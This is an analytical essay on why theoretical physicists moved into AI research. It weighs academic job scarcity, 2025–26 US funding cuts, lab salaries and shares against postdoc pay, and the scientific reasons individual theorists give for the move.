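The National Science Foundation (NSF), which also pays for theory at universities, has been less stable. In 2025 it canceled over a thousand grants, though courts later reinstated many, according to APS News' *Enrollment in US physics graduate programs declined in fall 2025* (2026). Congress then largely rejected the Trump administration's proposed deep cuts, but the money has been slow to reach researchers. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the NSF was behind even its reduced pace of the year before, and that the administration had proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 54% for 2027 and that of the DOE's Office of Science by 13%. In June the NSF cut the budgets of hundreds of science programs by up to 30%, according to Eos' *NSF cuts hundreds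 of science program budgets* (2026).

More new physics PhDs are also leaving the United States. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that the share of non-citizens who had left by the winter after their degree rose from 16% for the class of 2023–24 to 29% for the class of 2024–25. This was the largest one-year rise in about three decades of data. Among US citizens, the share rose from 9% to 12%, according to *Young scientists in US reconsider their future* (Feder, 2026). Two years earlier it had been about 5%.

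Over the previous decades, the share of non-citizens who left the country had varied a good deal from year to year, while the share of citizens who left had been mostly stable. Mulvey's survey didn't ask people why they left, though Mulvey is certain that changes to science funding and visas played a part. Those who left may also still work in physics, since a theorist who takes a postdoc in Munich counts as an emigrant.

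The economists Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 scientists about leaving research, but all of them were biomedical scientists. Feder reports that 44% thought in spring 2025 that they were likely to stay in academia, while 66% recalled thinking so six months earlier. Because the economists asked both questions in the same survey, people who had become unhappy may have remembered their old views as more optimistic than they were. Biomedical scientists also depend on a different agency, the National Institutes of Health. The survey therefore provides little evidence about physicists, and none about how many of them prefer AI.

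Fewer people are starting a physics PhD as well. First-year enrollment in PhD-granting departments fell by 8%, or 270 students, in fall 2025, according to *Federal Funding and Visa Uncertainty Shape Fall 2026 Graduate Admissions in Physics* (Mulvey and Owens, 2026). Apart from the pandemic year of 2020, it was the largest drop since 1994. International students accounted for 171 of the 270. More than half of the 81 departments in a follow-up survey made fewer offers to international students for fall 2026. One department chair said a 10% cut to the teaching budget meant a 10% smaller graduate program. Feder cites early estimates of a further 13% to 18% drop, which would leave first-year classes 20% to 25% smaller than in 2024.

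If universities freeze hiring, *H* falls at once, but the smaller classes won't reduce *P* until about 2032, because a PhD takes around six years. Current postdocs would therefore compete with as many people as before for fewer openings. Students who started in 2025 or 2026 might eventually face less competition, if hiring recovers by then.

### What scarcity can explain

Woit dates the bad job market in particle theory to around 1970. In December 1993, when US universities were producing about 1,350 physics PhDs a year, Kirby and Czujko (1993) described concern that even the best students and postdocs faced "an extremely difficult job market". Eight years later, *The Physics Job Market* (Kirby and Czujko, 2001) reported steady improvement, much of it due to a strong economy and the growth of high-tech industry. Hiring in particle theory roughly doubled around the same time, then fell by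 almost half after 2007. By 2013 it had fallen nearly to its 1990s level, although US universities were by then producing more physics PhDs.

Theorists left physics throughout this period, mostly for work outside AI. In early 2010, when faculty hiring was at its lowest, Woit heard from friends in finance that their companies were recruiting again, and he thought this lucky for physicists with no hope of an academic job. The shortage of academic jobs helped banks recruit physicists then, as it later helped AI laboratories, so the shortage alone doesn't determine where people go when they leave physics.

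The timing is also evidence against scarcity as the main cause. Hiring fell most steeply in 2008 and 2009, several years before AI companies began to recruit theorists. After 2010, it was low but fairly steady in the available counts. If the shortage stayed much the same while more people moved to AI, something else must have changed, most likely on the AI side. This argument is weaker because there are no counts after 2017, so a second collapse in hiring could have gone unrecorded.

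The scarcity of permanent jobs probably did affect how many theorists were available. At any time, several hundred high-energy theorists are on two- or three-year contracts, and most of them will not get a permanent job. Because these contracts are so short, a company can always find some theorists who will soon need a job. This would help explain why AI companies could recruit good theorists quickly once they wanted them.

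If the scarcity of permanent jobs led theorists to leave physics, those who reached the faculty market in 2009 should have left more often than those who reached it in 2005. String theorists should also have left more often as their share of the jobs fell. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

Some theorists who moved to AI, such as Kaplan, already had permanent jobs, so a shortage of such jobs can't have been their direct reason for moving. Tenured theorists still need grants to pay students and postdocs, so the funding troubles of 2025 and 2026 could push some of them out. But Kaplan had left years before those troubles began.

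## How much of the move does pay explain?

Pay probably explains much of why theorists left universities, but less of why some of them chose AI. In 2026 a frontier lab's base salary is more than four times a new postdoc's, and the shares can be worth more than the salary. But in the mid-2010s ordinary companies were already paying new physics PhDs about twice what postdocs earned, and some of the best-known movers joined AI before labs paid this much. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of pay on physicists in particular.

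### Salaries in 2026

No single survey covers all the jobs a theorist might take. For postdocs, UCSF's *Pay and Benefits* gives the minimum salaries at the University of California. The best available figure for professors, from NCSES's *Median annual salary of U.S. residing full-time employed doctoral scientists and engineers*, covers everyone on the tenure track with a science doctorate. Sigma Pi Sigma reports AIP's median for new physics PhDs in the private sector. For nonprofits, NCSES's *Median basic annual salary for research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* gives a median for new PhDs in the physical sciences. The AI lab salary comes from an Anthropic advertisement for researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making models behave as intended.

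| Job in the United States | Annual salary, without shares | Date |
|---|---:|---|
| First-year postdoc, University of California | $71,491 | From October 2026 |
| Tenure-track professor, all sciences | $96,000 | 2023 |
| New physics PhD, private sector | $125,000 | Classes of 2021 and 2022 |
| New physical-science PhD, any nonprofit | $97,500 | 2024 |
| Alignment researcher, Anthropic | $315,000–$340,000 | January 2026 |

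Theorists get postdocs at about this salary. UC Irvine's *Postdoctoral Scholar* (2025), an advertisement for jobs in particle theory, offered $69,073 to $82,836, the same range as the university's pay scale at the time. Fermilab, the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, offered up to $100,133 for jobs starting in fall 2026, according to its *Theory Division / Particle Theory Research Associate*. Both are a little generous by national standards, since new physical-science PhDs taking postdocs in 2024 had a median salary of $65,000, according to NCSES's *Expected Median Salaries for Doctorate Recipients Are Highest in the Industry Sector*. Postdoc pay has also improved. The University of California's starting minimum rose by 29% between May 2022 and October 2026, including a final 3.5% that the University of California (2026) confirmed in May.

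The $96,000 for professors is a rough guide to what a new physics professor earns, because it includes other sciences and people nearing their tenure review. AIP's median for new physics PhDs in academic jobs is only $66,000, but few of those jobs can be professorships. Tenure doesn't close the gap with industry, since tenured scientists earned a median of $120,000 in 2023, the same as NCSES reports for new physical-science PhDs who went into industry in 2024.

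Private-sector starting pay for new physics PhDs doesn't vary much by field. Gary (2025), in *Business, STEM jobs offer strong starting salaries to new physics PhDs*, reports AIP data for the classes of 2018 to 2022. Median starting salaries were at least $115,000 in software, data science, engineering and physics, and highest in business, at $132,000.

Frontier labs pay far more than any of these. In April 2026, Anthropic advertised $350,000 to $500,000 for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and up to $560,000 for *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. The interpretability job required at least five years of experience building software, so a string theorist could hardly have expected the top of the range. Many salaries at OpenAI start at just over $200,000, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

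All three Anthropic jobs are in safety research, so a physicist who chooses safety over capabilities doesn't necessarily earn less. The employer matters more. Someone who takes a nonprofit job at $97,500 instead of the Anthropic job at $315,000 gives up $217,500 a year. Nonprofits that work on AI safety may well pay more than $97,500, because they compete for people who can program. New computer science PhDs at nonprofits of all kinds earned a median of $140,000.

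### Shares

Frontier labs also pay their staff in shares. Fore cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million in stock in 2025. Google paid about a sixth as much, adjusted for inflation, before it went public in 2004.

Anthropic's average is similar. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports, citing the company's prospectus, that compensation cost $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. The advertised salaries are less than half of this, so most of the compensation is presumably in shares.

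These averages don't show what a physicist typically receives, because they cover everyone from recruiters to executives and a few enormous packages can raise them a lot. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell. There had never been a public market for Anthropic's shares when the company filed to go public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of October 26.

The only figures that concern physicists come from Peter Woit, who had been attacking OpenAI's publicity about its physics results. In fall 2026 he wrote that OpenAI research scientists at one grade averaged $1.45 million a year, and that he had heard from a reliable source of at least one $2 million package for a research mathematician or physicist there. The larger figure is secondhand, but neither looks implausible beside an average stock award of $1.5 million. Woit was discussing a group made up mostly of visiting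 scientists, whose terms may be quite different from those of permanent staff.

### Six years of postdocs or six years at a lab

Suppose that a theorist who has just finished a PhD can either spend six years in postdocs or join a lab immediately. Six years is at the upper end of the average wait for a faculty job in particle theory. On the University of California's scale for October 2026, which rises with experience, the postdocs would pay

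$71,491 + $74,140 + $76,881 + $79,727 + $82,677 + $85,736 = $470,652

At the lab, we can take the bottom of Anthropic's January range and assume no raises at all:

6 × $315,000 = $1,890,000

Over six years, the lab pays four times as much as the university, a difference of about $1.42 million before tax. An ordinary private-sector job at $125,000 a year would pay $750,000 over the same period. So only about $280,000 of the difference comes from leaving the university, and the other $1.14 million comes from getting into a frontier lab.

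Small changes to the assumptions don't matter much. A theorist who first spent six months learning machine learning without pay would still earn $1.73 million. Future union contracts will probably raise the postdoc scale, but the lab would probably give raises too. Shares could matter a great deal. At Anthropic's average compensation cost, six years would come to $7.7 million, or 16 times the postdoc total. That assumes a new researcher gets the company average and the average stays at the level of one very good quarter.

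The bigger problem is that most theorists don't have an offer from a lab. If someone leaving physics has a 10% chance of a lab job and otherwise takes an ordinary private-sector job, their expected earnings over the six years are $864,000. That is still much more than a postdoc pays, but they could have gotten most of the increase without AI.

### AI researchers' earnings from 2001 to 2021

The best evidence on how pay relates to leaving the university comes from Akcigit and colleagues, who studied 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. They used a large database of academic papers, which gives authors' names and institutions but not their salaries. For each author, they searched Census records for people with a matching name who lived within 50 miles of the institution. They then checked employment records to see which of these people had worked at the institution within two years of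 the paper. This identified 63% of the authors. The employment records, which come from state unemployment insurance, also gave each person's employer and quarterly earnings from 2001 to 2021.

The study offers little direct evidence about physicists. People counted as AI researchers if the field they had published in most was one of seven, which included machine learning, computer vision and data science but not physics. A theorist who joined an AI company would count only after publishing more papers in one of those fields than in any branch of physics, which could take many years. The data also end before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the bidding for researchers that followed.

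Subject to those limits, the pay gap between sectors widened greatly among top earners. The table shows the minimum earnings for the top 1% and top 10% of AI researchers in each sector, in 2015 dollars.

| AI researchers | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Academia, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

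The pay gap between industry and academia for the top 1% of AI researchers grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to over $1.5 million. For scientists in all fields, it grew by 75%. Most AI researchers in industry earned far less than these sums. Between 2011 and 2021, men in industry averaged $158,000 and women $113,000, compared with $93,000 and $77,000 in academia.

The figures include salary, exercised stock options and vested shares. They leave out unexercised options and any later rise in the share price, which could account for nearly all the money made by someone who joined a successful startup early.

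Akcigit and colleagues also compared AI researchers who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with others of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Using other movers as the comparison group makes sense because people who change jobs usually get a raise wherever they go. Three years later, the earnings of those who had gone to industry were 63% higher relative to the comparison group. Among scientists in all fields, the figure was 23%.

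Two years before the move, the people who went to industry were earning about $57,000, compared with about $90,000 for those who later changed universities. Many of those who went to industry were therefore probably students or postdocs. A 63% raise on today's starting postdoc salary would give about $117,000, which is close to ordinary private-sector pay for a new physics PhD and far below a frontier lab's. So the average move in the study was probably more like joining an ordinary software company than joining Anthropic in 2026.

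Those who moved to industry also wrote 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison would predict, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65%. Their patents rose by 530%, though from only about 0.06 a year. Fewer papers needn't mean less research, since companies leave many results unpublished. But a theorist who cares about publishing might see publishing less as a drawback of moving, and part of the higher pay may compensate for it.

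All these results cover only people who stayed outside academia for the year of the move and the three years after it. Of everyone who left a university for industry, about 70% stayed there over the next five years. The 63% excludes those who returned, who may have gained less or disliked the work.

Academic AI researchers did move to industry more often as pay rose. The share moving each year grew from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. For those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021, about six times the rate for older researchers. After 2017, all of the growth among those under 40 came from moves to companies more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, a group that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of this growth may come from its reclassification.

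The companies that paid more than universities were also acquiring data and computing power that universities couldn't match. The gaps in pay and resources grew together, and Akcigit and colleagues don't try to separate their effects, so their work doesn't establish that pay drew people out.

### Did theorists move for the money?

Physicists could find well-paid work before the move to AI began. Mulvey found a median starting salary of $105,000 in the private sector for the classes of 2015 and 2016. In what appears to be an earlier round of the same survey, Feder reported $99,000 in the private sector and $48,000 for university postdocs. The ratio was about two to one then and is about the same today. Since the ordinary private-sector premium has hardly changed, it can't explain why theorists began moving to AI when they did.

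Anyone in a theory postdoc in 2016 had probably accepted half of what they could earn elsewhere, so they presumably cared less about money than the classmates who had already left. But someone who turns down twice their pay might still accept four times as much, plus shares. If many theorists are like this, lab salaries could explain much of the recent movement.

Finance is a check on this idea, because if trading firms offered theorists as much as the labs do, pay couldn't explain why anyone preferred AI. But AIP's $132,000 median for business mixes finance with other work and covers only first jobs, so it is a poor guide to what the best-paid physicists in finance earn. The comparison is most useful for the mid-2010s, when physicists new to machine learning had little reason to expect a fortune from it, so those who chose it over finance must have had another reason.

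Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the two former theorists among Anthropic's founders, are now extremely rich, but the size of their fortunes is poor evidence of why they moved. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) bases its $14 billion figure on a holding of about 240 million shares each. In February 2026, Forbes had estimated each founder's wealth at over $3.7 billion. If outsiders' estimates could nearly quadruple in eight months, the founders can't have had much idea of what their shares would be worth when they started the company. They may still have hoped to get rich, as founders often do. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they made that pledge after becoming rich, so it doesn't settle what they wanted beforehand, and they would still keep about $2.8 billion each.

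Some people in AI were highly paid even in the early years, though. Pay for the top 1% in industry had passed $1 million well before 2021. Those packages presumably went to established machine-learning researchers, but a physicist entering the field could see what they might earn if they succeeded.

Safety jobs outside the labs are better evidence that money wasn't everything. A theorist who could have joined a frontier lab and chose a nonprofit was probably giving up more than $200,000 a year, and perhaps much more in shares. But a nonprofit salary of $97,500 is 50% above the median postdoc salary, so a postdoc with no lab offer would usually get a raise by moving to a safety nonprofit. The choice therefore proves little unless we know what else the person was offered, and there don't seem to be any counts of physicists who turned down a lab for a nonprofit.

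People probably understate the role of money when they describe their own motives. Physicists admire colleagues who care about ideas, and few would want to tell an interviewer, a former supervisor or a new employer that they moved for the salary. Woit wrote that he normally objects to explaining scientists' choices by their pay, but thought it worth raising for the theorists working with OpenAI. His dislike of the project may have made that explanation more attractive to him. People can also be sincere when they mention a job's intellectual appeal first, even if the salary is what allowed them to consider it.

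Very high pay doesn't always keep people, either. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, a year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. This is one extreme case, and at that level of pay another million may not matter much.

Tenured professors are a useful comparison with postdocs because they already have secure jobs. At the median salary of $120,000 for tenured scientists, a professor would earn $720,000 over six years, so moving to a lab at $315,000 a year would add $1.17 million in salary alone. A postdoc would gain more, $1.42 million, and would have no tenure to give up. If only pay and job security mattered, postdocs should be much keener to move than professors. But a higher rate among postdocs wouldn't prove that only these mattered, since younger people also find it easier to retrain and relocate. The recent moves by senior theorists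 are even harder to interpret, because the labs were also offering better models and more computing.

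## What did AI offer as a subject that fundamental physics did not?

Theorists who moved to AI say it gave them quick experiments, simple questions that nobody had answered, and work whose effects they could see. In particle physics, by contrast, the next big collider is decades away. But theorists in fields with plenty of data moved too, so a lack of experiments can explain only some of the moves. Some theorists also thought AI would matter more than anything else they could study. These reasons all come from the theorists themselves, mostly those for whom the move went well, and at least two of them have explained their move in more than one way.

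### Yao's comparison with thermodynamics

The fullest account of the scientific reasons is Shunyu Yao's essay *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025). Yao left a theoretical physics postdoc at Berkeley for Anthropic in 2024 and wrote the essay a year later, as he moved to Google DeepMind. He says he mostly wanted a field with more opportunities for young people. He thought theoretical physics was amazing training but had been running out of experiments for many years. Without experiments, in his view, it is hard to judge objectively how important a theory is, and physicists can't settle disagreements by measurement.

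Yao was choosing between AI and quantum computing. He expected quantum computers to become important but thought progress depended mainly on better hardware. He told 周 that building hardware was neither his strength nor his main interest. In AI, he could test an idea himself by training a model.

The essay compares AI to the study of heat in the 17th century, when nobody knew what heat was but people could still measure how gases behaved. Boyle's law says that for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature, the pressure *p* and the volume *V* satisfy

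*pV* = constant

so squeezing the gas into half the space doubles the pressure. Yao argues that people found enough laws of this kind to guide work on heat engines, long before they had the right theory. His modern example is the scaling law, which relates the size of a neural network to its performance. In its simplest form,

*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀/*N*)^α

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *N*₀ and α are constants that researchers find by experiment. In the 2020 paper on language models by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, α was about 0.076, so a network ten times larger had a loss about 16% lower, provided it had enough data. Nobody had derived that number from a theory of how networks learn.

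Yao's history is a little loose. He mentions phlogiston as the mistaken theory of the time, but it was mainly a theory of burning and became popular after Boyle's work. The comparison with a gas is also limited because a scaling law describes something people have built, and they may have built it wrong. Kaplan said in his 2025 talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* that when a scaling law seems to fail, he first suspects that his team made a mistake in the training.

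Dan Roberts, a theorist who was about to join OpenAI, made a similar comparison in a 2024 podcast interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*. He put more weight on what happened later, when physicists derived the gas laws from the statistics of molecules. He thinks researchers can understand neural networks in the same way, starting from their parameters. Yao described a field where careful measurement already yields results, while Roberts thinks there is also a deep theory to find. Looking for that theory is closer to what most theorists trained for, but it is riskier, since nobody knows whether one exists for the largest models.

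In the essay, Yao is less enthusiastic about employers. He loved seeing his research improve a leading model immediately, but he left Anthropic after a year. He attributes about 40% of that decision to the company's public statements about China and the rest to reasons he mostly can't disclose. He also didn't want to know only one lab's way of working, a risk because the labs no longer publish their core research.

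### How long it takes to test an idea

Particle physicists can wait a whole career for an idea to be tested. In 1981 Edward Witten suggested that undiscovered particles slightly heavier than the Higgs boson could explain why the Higgs is so light compared with the mass scale of quantum gravity. As Wolchover (2026) recounts in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) should have had enough energy to make these particles. It found the Higgs in 2012, but none of the others. Theorists had waited about 30 years for the test, and the result gave them little idea of what to try next.

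The wait for the next one could be longer. CERN hopes to build a 91-kilometer collider, but its member countries won't formally approve it before 2028. It would collide electrons first, then protons at about seven times the LHC's energy starting around the end of the century. A theorist who finished a PhD this year would be about 100 by then. US physicists want a muon collider instead, which would smash together heavier relatives of the electron. It would take roughly 30 years and cost $10 billion to $20 billion.

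Telescopes can be much quicker. Adam Brown, a Stanford theorist who leads a team at Google DeepMind, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview that physicists often do better with small experiments such as BICEP, at the South Pole, which cost tens of millions of dollars. The second version of BICEP began observing in 2010. In 2014 its team announced signs of gravitational waves from the very early universe, and within a year a joint analysis with the Planck satellite team showed that dust in our own galaxy could account for the signal. Testing that one idea still took about five years. Cosmologists also have only one universe to study and, as Brown pointed out, can't rerun the Big Bang with different settings.

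With a small neural network, the same cycle can take an afternoon. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A network with 100 million parameters that trains on 2 billion tokens needs

6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

A single AI chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. A network a tenth of that size, trained on a tenth of the data, would take two minutes. A physicist could therefore train a series of small networks in a day, plot their losses against their sizes on logarithmic scales, and see whether the points fall on a straight line, as a power law predicts.

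Kaplan gives the example of Andy Jones, who around 2021 was working alone with perhaps a single graphics chip. Jones wanted to know how AI systems that learn by playing games improve with more computing. Go needed too much computing, so he used Hex, a simpler board game. He trained networks with different amounts of computing and gave them chess-style ratings. When he plotted the ratings against computing, they formed remarkably straight lines. According to Kaplan, few people noticed at the time, though the same kind of training later became central to the leading models.

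Training one of the largest models, however, can take months and an enormous amount of money, and a trick that works on a small network may fail on a large one. Only a few companies can test whether it does, which is a good reason for a physicist who wants to do such experiments to join one of them. Even so, Brown said in 2024 that CERN cost far more than the big training runs of the time. The speed of smaller experiments also helps only with questions about neural networks, so a theorist who wants to know what dark matter is has to give up that question, at least for a while, to benefit from it.

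### Simple questions

Kaplan says he was trained as a physicist to look at the big picture and ask "really dumb things". Everyone in AI was saying that big data mattered, so he asked how big the data should be. People had noticed that larger models did better, and he asked how much better. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

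That question matters in practice. If a model's error falls exponentially with the amount of data, each extra million examples removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, and the error soon almost disappears. If it follows a power law, each doubling of the data removes a fixed fraction, so progress continues for a long time but every step needs twice as much data as the last. Kaplan points out that researchers can't tell whether a new method beats the trend until they know the trend precisely.

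Kaplan thinks many naive questions remain, because AI in its current form is only 10 to 15 years old. For example, nobody fully understands how a trained network works, though researchers can measure every part of it, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. He has found naive questions more useful than fancy techniques such as quantum field theory. He also says he and his colleagues were very lucky to find such precise trends. Other researchers must have asked equally simple questions and found nothing worth presenting.

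Jiang Xu, who studied physics up to a PhD and later joined OpenAI, told 周 that he had felt he was born about a hundred years too late. He said that in the early 20th century even second-rate physicists could do first-rate work, a remark usually credited to Paul Dirac. He thinks AI now looks much as physics did then. Brown similarly said that in modern physics people have already had many of the good ideas that look good, which leaves the good ideas that look bad.

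### Work with visible effects

Misha Laskin did a PhD at Chicago in many-body quantum physics, which overlaps with condensed-matter theory. He told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu that he had loved the work but had become an expert in a very narrow part of science, and that even if he succeeded, he might wait decades to learn whether it had mattered. "Maybe I was just impatient," he said. He first started a company that predicted how much stock shops would need, but didn't find it fulfilling. Then he saw AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and decided that AI was the impactful science of his time.

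Yao was harsher about his own past, telling 周 that nobody would call his PhD papers bad but that they had almost no effect on the world. In a 2024 career talk, *From Branes to Strings*, Marjorie Schillo, a string cosmologist who became a machine-learning engineer, put "immediate tangible impact" first among the advantages of a technology start-up. Her company automates messages for property managers, so for her, impact meant saving the company money and making other people's jobs easier.

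Brown said that if he hadn't written one of his physics papers, perhaps nobody would have written it for years, or ever. He guessed that only 100 to 300 people work in his kind of high-energy theory, while thousands work on AI, where somebody else would soon have had the same idea. Yet he thought even a few days' work on AI could have more impact than all the physics papers a person ever wrote.

One way to measure a researcher's contribution is to multiply the value of a result by how much sooner it arrives because of their work. By this measure, improving a widely used AI model one week sooner could be worth more than reaching a result about black holes ten years sooner. But the comparison depends on how much one values knowing about black holes for its own sake, and many theorists chose physics because they valued such knowledge highly.

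### The belief that AI would matter most

Kaplan told Wolchover he had thought AI might progress faster than almost any field in the history of science and become the most important thing to happen in our lifetimes, so it "seemed obvious" that he should work on it. Roberts recalled that while he was deciding where to work, a partner at Sequoia compared OpenAI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The partner's point was that physicists joined the project in the 1940s because it was the place to be, and that OpenAI was now that place. Roberts said the comparison was about scale and ambition rather than harm.

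Intelligence can also appeal to physicists as a subject. Roberts said that he had once seen questions about the mind as belonging to the humanities, and that AI let him think about them in some of the same ways as questions about the physical world. The cosmologist Max Tegmark moved into studying intelligence without leaving his university. According to MIT's page *Max Tegmark*, he spent his first 25 years in research mainly on cosmology and quantum information, and now mostly uses physics methods to understand biological and artificial intelligence. Concern about the risks of AI contributed to his move. 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work on AI and algorithmic news selection* traces his early efforts on AI safety to a January 2015 resolution to stop complaining about things without trying to fix them.

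Roberts mentioned a stranger argument he had heard from other theorists, that someone who wants a physics question answered as soon as possible should perhaps work on AI, because AI might answer it before any human does. In 2024, Roberts didn't know how seriously anyone took this. The argument has become much easier to take seriously since then, but it applies only to physicists who care more about having the answer than about finding it themselves.

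The astrophysicist David Hogg disputes that assumption. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) quotes him as writing that people in astrophysics want to do astrophysics, rather than to learn the answers. If Hogg is right about most theorists, few of them would switch fields to get answers faster. Cecilia Garraffo, a former pen-and-paper theorist who leads a group applying AI to astronomy at Harvard, told Sokol that what she loves is chasing the truth, and that astronomers should use any tool that finds it faster. However, both Hogg and Garraffo have stayed in astrophysics.

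### Can a lack of experiments explain the moves?

Yao's complaint fits particle theory and quantum gravity best, though taken literally it is too strong even there. The LHC will run for at least another decade. Matt Strassler, a particle physicist affiliated with Harvard, told Wolchover that light, unknown particles could still be undetected in its data, for example as an excess of muon pairs. But for years particle physics experiments have mostly confirmed a theory from the 1970s, and Brown called the field a victim of its own success.

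The complaint about scarce data doesn't fit other areas of physics well. Cosmologists have so many observations that Sokol describes astrophysics as already mostly data science and math. Adrian Bayer, a cosmologist who had tried particle physics and quantum gravity, says in the Simons Foundation's *Adrian Bayer* (2026) that he chose cosmology because he could apply his models to observations as they came in. A shortage of data is therefore very unlikely to be why Tegmark left cosmology. Condensed-matter theorists are usually even better off, because many experiments in their field fit in one laboratory.

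Ekin Dogus Cubuk's career almost reverses Yao's argument. Cubuk, who works on the physics of solids, says in Physics Today that he expected to stay in academia but saw professors spending much of their time on grant proposals (*Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, 2026). A friend at Google reported doing more theoretical physics there than he had in academia. Cubuk joined Google, stayed for eight years, and then left to start a company, partly because solid-state physics needs experiments and it was hard to build a laboratory inside a big software company.

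For others the job market mattered more than the science. Schillo applied for tenure-track jobs for two years, got none, and said that "academia made the decision for me". A former gauge theorist who blogs as iohanngrig and now works at Amazon also blames the shortage of faculty jobs, and an academic timetable that didn't suit the life they wanted.

| Person | Earlier field | Main reasons given |
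|---|---|---|
| Yao | Theoretical physics | Opportunities for young people, ideas he could test |
| Kaplan | Particle physics, cosmology, string theory | Slow progress in physics, importance of AI |
| Brown | High-energy theory | No single story, but AI's speed and impact |
| Roberts | Theoretical physics | Close link between theory and experiment, interest in intelligence |
| Laskin | Many-body quantum physics | Narrow field, long wait to see any effect |
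| Cubuk | Solid-state physics | More research, no grant proposals |
| Tegmark | Cosmology | Intelligence as a physics problem, concern about AI |
| Schillo | String cosmology | No faculty job or third postdoc |
| iohanngrig | Gauge theory | Few faculty jobs, slow academic careers |

The two people who give the job market as their main reason work outside the frontier labs, while most of those who give scientific reasons have worked at one. With nine people, this could be chance. Alternatively, the strongest candidates may have had more choice, or people who end up somewhere prestigious may prefer to remember having chosen it.

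There is some evidence that people tidy their reasons afterwards. In his 2025 talk, Kaplan said that he had grown a little frustrated and bored with physics, and that he hadn't believed friends who kept telling him AI was becoming a big deal. Wolchover's article, seven months later, presents the choice as obvious and doesn't mention the boredom or doubts. Both accounts could be true, since he could have been skeptical first and convinced later, but the second is simpler and suits the co-founder of an AI company. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) leaves open whether Kaplan really believes his forecast in Wolchover's article that AI may soon replace theoretical physicists, or is just promoting his company.

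Mike, the physicist who wrote *AI chased me from academia* (2026), usually tells people that he became interested in AI after ChatGPT came out. He writes that this is technically true, but that a Twitter thread about an unstable chatbot convinced him that AI would overtake humans, which he finds more embarrassing. When an interviewer asked Roberts whether so many physicists were in AI by coincidence, through herd behavior or because they were well suited to it, he said yes to all three.

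Not everyone found AI more interesting than physics. Mike studied neural networks at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and had a lot less fun than he would have had doing physics. Schillo listed inspiring subject matter as an advantage of academia, not of her start-up.

The dates also don't show whether physicists left because physics disappointed them or because AI attracted them. In 2012, which Roberts calls the big year for deep learning, the LHC found the Higgs but no other new particles. Particle theorists therefore lost hope of quick discoveries at about the time that AI became exciting. Some condensed-matter theorists moved too, though they had no such disappointment, which suggests that AI would have attracted physicists anyway. To measure how much the disappointment added, we would need to know whether particle theorists left at a higher rate, but nobody seems to have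 compared the rates.

### Open problems in physics, small improvements in AI

Physics still has unanswered questions. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, doesn't include anything that could make up dark matter or explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Witten's puzzle about the Higgs is still unsolved. Brown himself thinks there is room for completely new ideas, and points out that in the 1970s physicists found a new way to understand theories they had already had for years. Adam Falkowski, a particle physicist in Paris who is skeptical about future colliders, now looks for new mathematical patterns in the equations for particle collisions.

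Cari Cesarotti, a postdoc in CERN's theory group, thinks the field needs people who will sit down and think of new solutions. She told Wolchover that talk of a dead field had become self-fulfilling, because it pushed talented people towards subjects where it was easier to make an impact. This is a good reply to the claim that no problems are left, but it doesn't help much with Yao's difficulty, which is that a theorist might find the right answer and never learn that it was right. Strassler said that physics had been easy for 125 years, with one discovery leading to the next, and that this lucky period could return tomorrow or next century.

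AI work can also be less exciting than the theorists' stories suggest. The blogger iohanngrig contrasts a year spent on one publishable physics problem with a year of ten small improvements in industry, none of them worth a paper. For the first year after moving, iohanngrig felt the work wasn't substantial enough. Schillo hadn't found much use for higher-level abstraction in machine learning. Neither works at a frontier lab, but Kaplan describes progress there in fairly similar terms. He says AI researchers found a simple way to make AI better and are "turning that crank", rather than that they suddenly got smart.

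Much of academic physics is incremental too, and a small improvement to a model that millions of people use may matter more than a clever paper with 20 readers. A drawback of a fast field is that other people can quickly overtake years of work. Laskin was about to present his research at a conference in New Orleans in 2022 when ChatGPT came out. He had been trying to make AI systems that could handle many kinds of task, and after playing with the chatbot he concluded that language models had already solved that problem. He gave the talk, wondering why he was saying the words, and dropped everything he was working on when he got home.

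## Who moved between 2014 and 2022, and by what routes?

Theoretical physicists moved into AI by four main routes between 2014 and 2022. Some took a paid training year at Google, and others went straight from a postdoc to a research job at a technology company. A third route was to start part-time while still a professor, as Jared Kaplan did. The fourth was through friendships among physicists, which help explain why several of them started Anthropic together in 2021.

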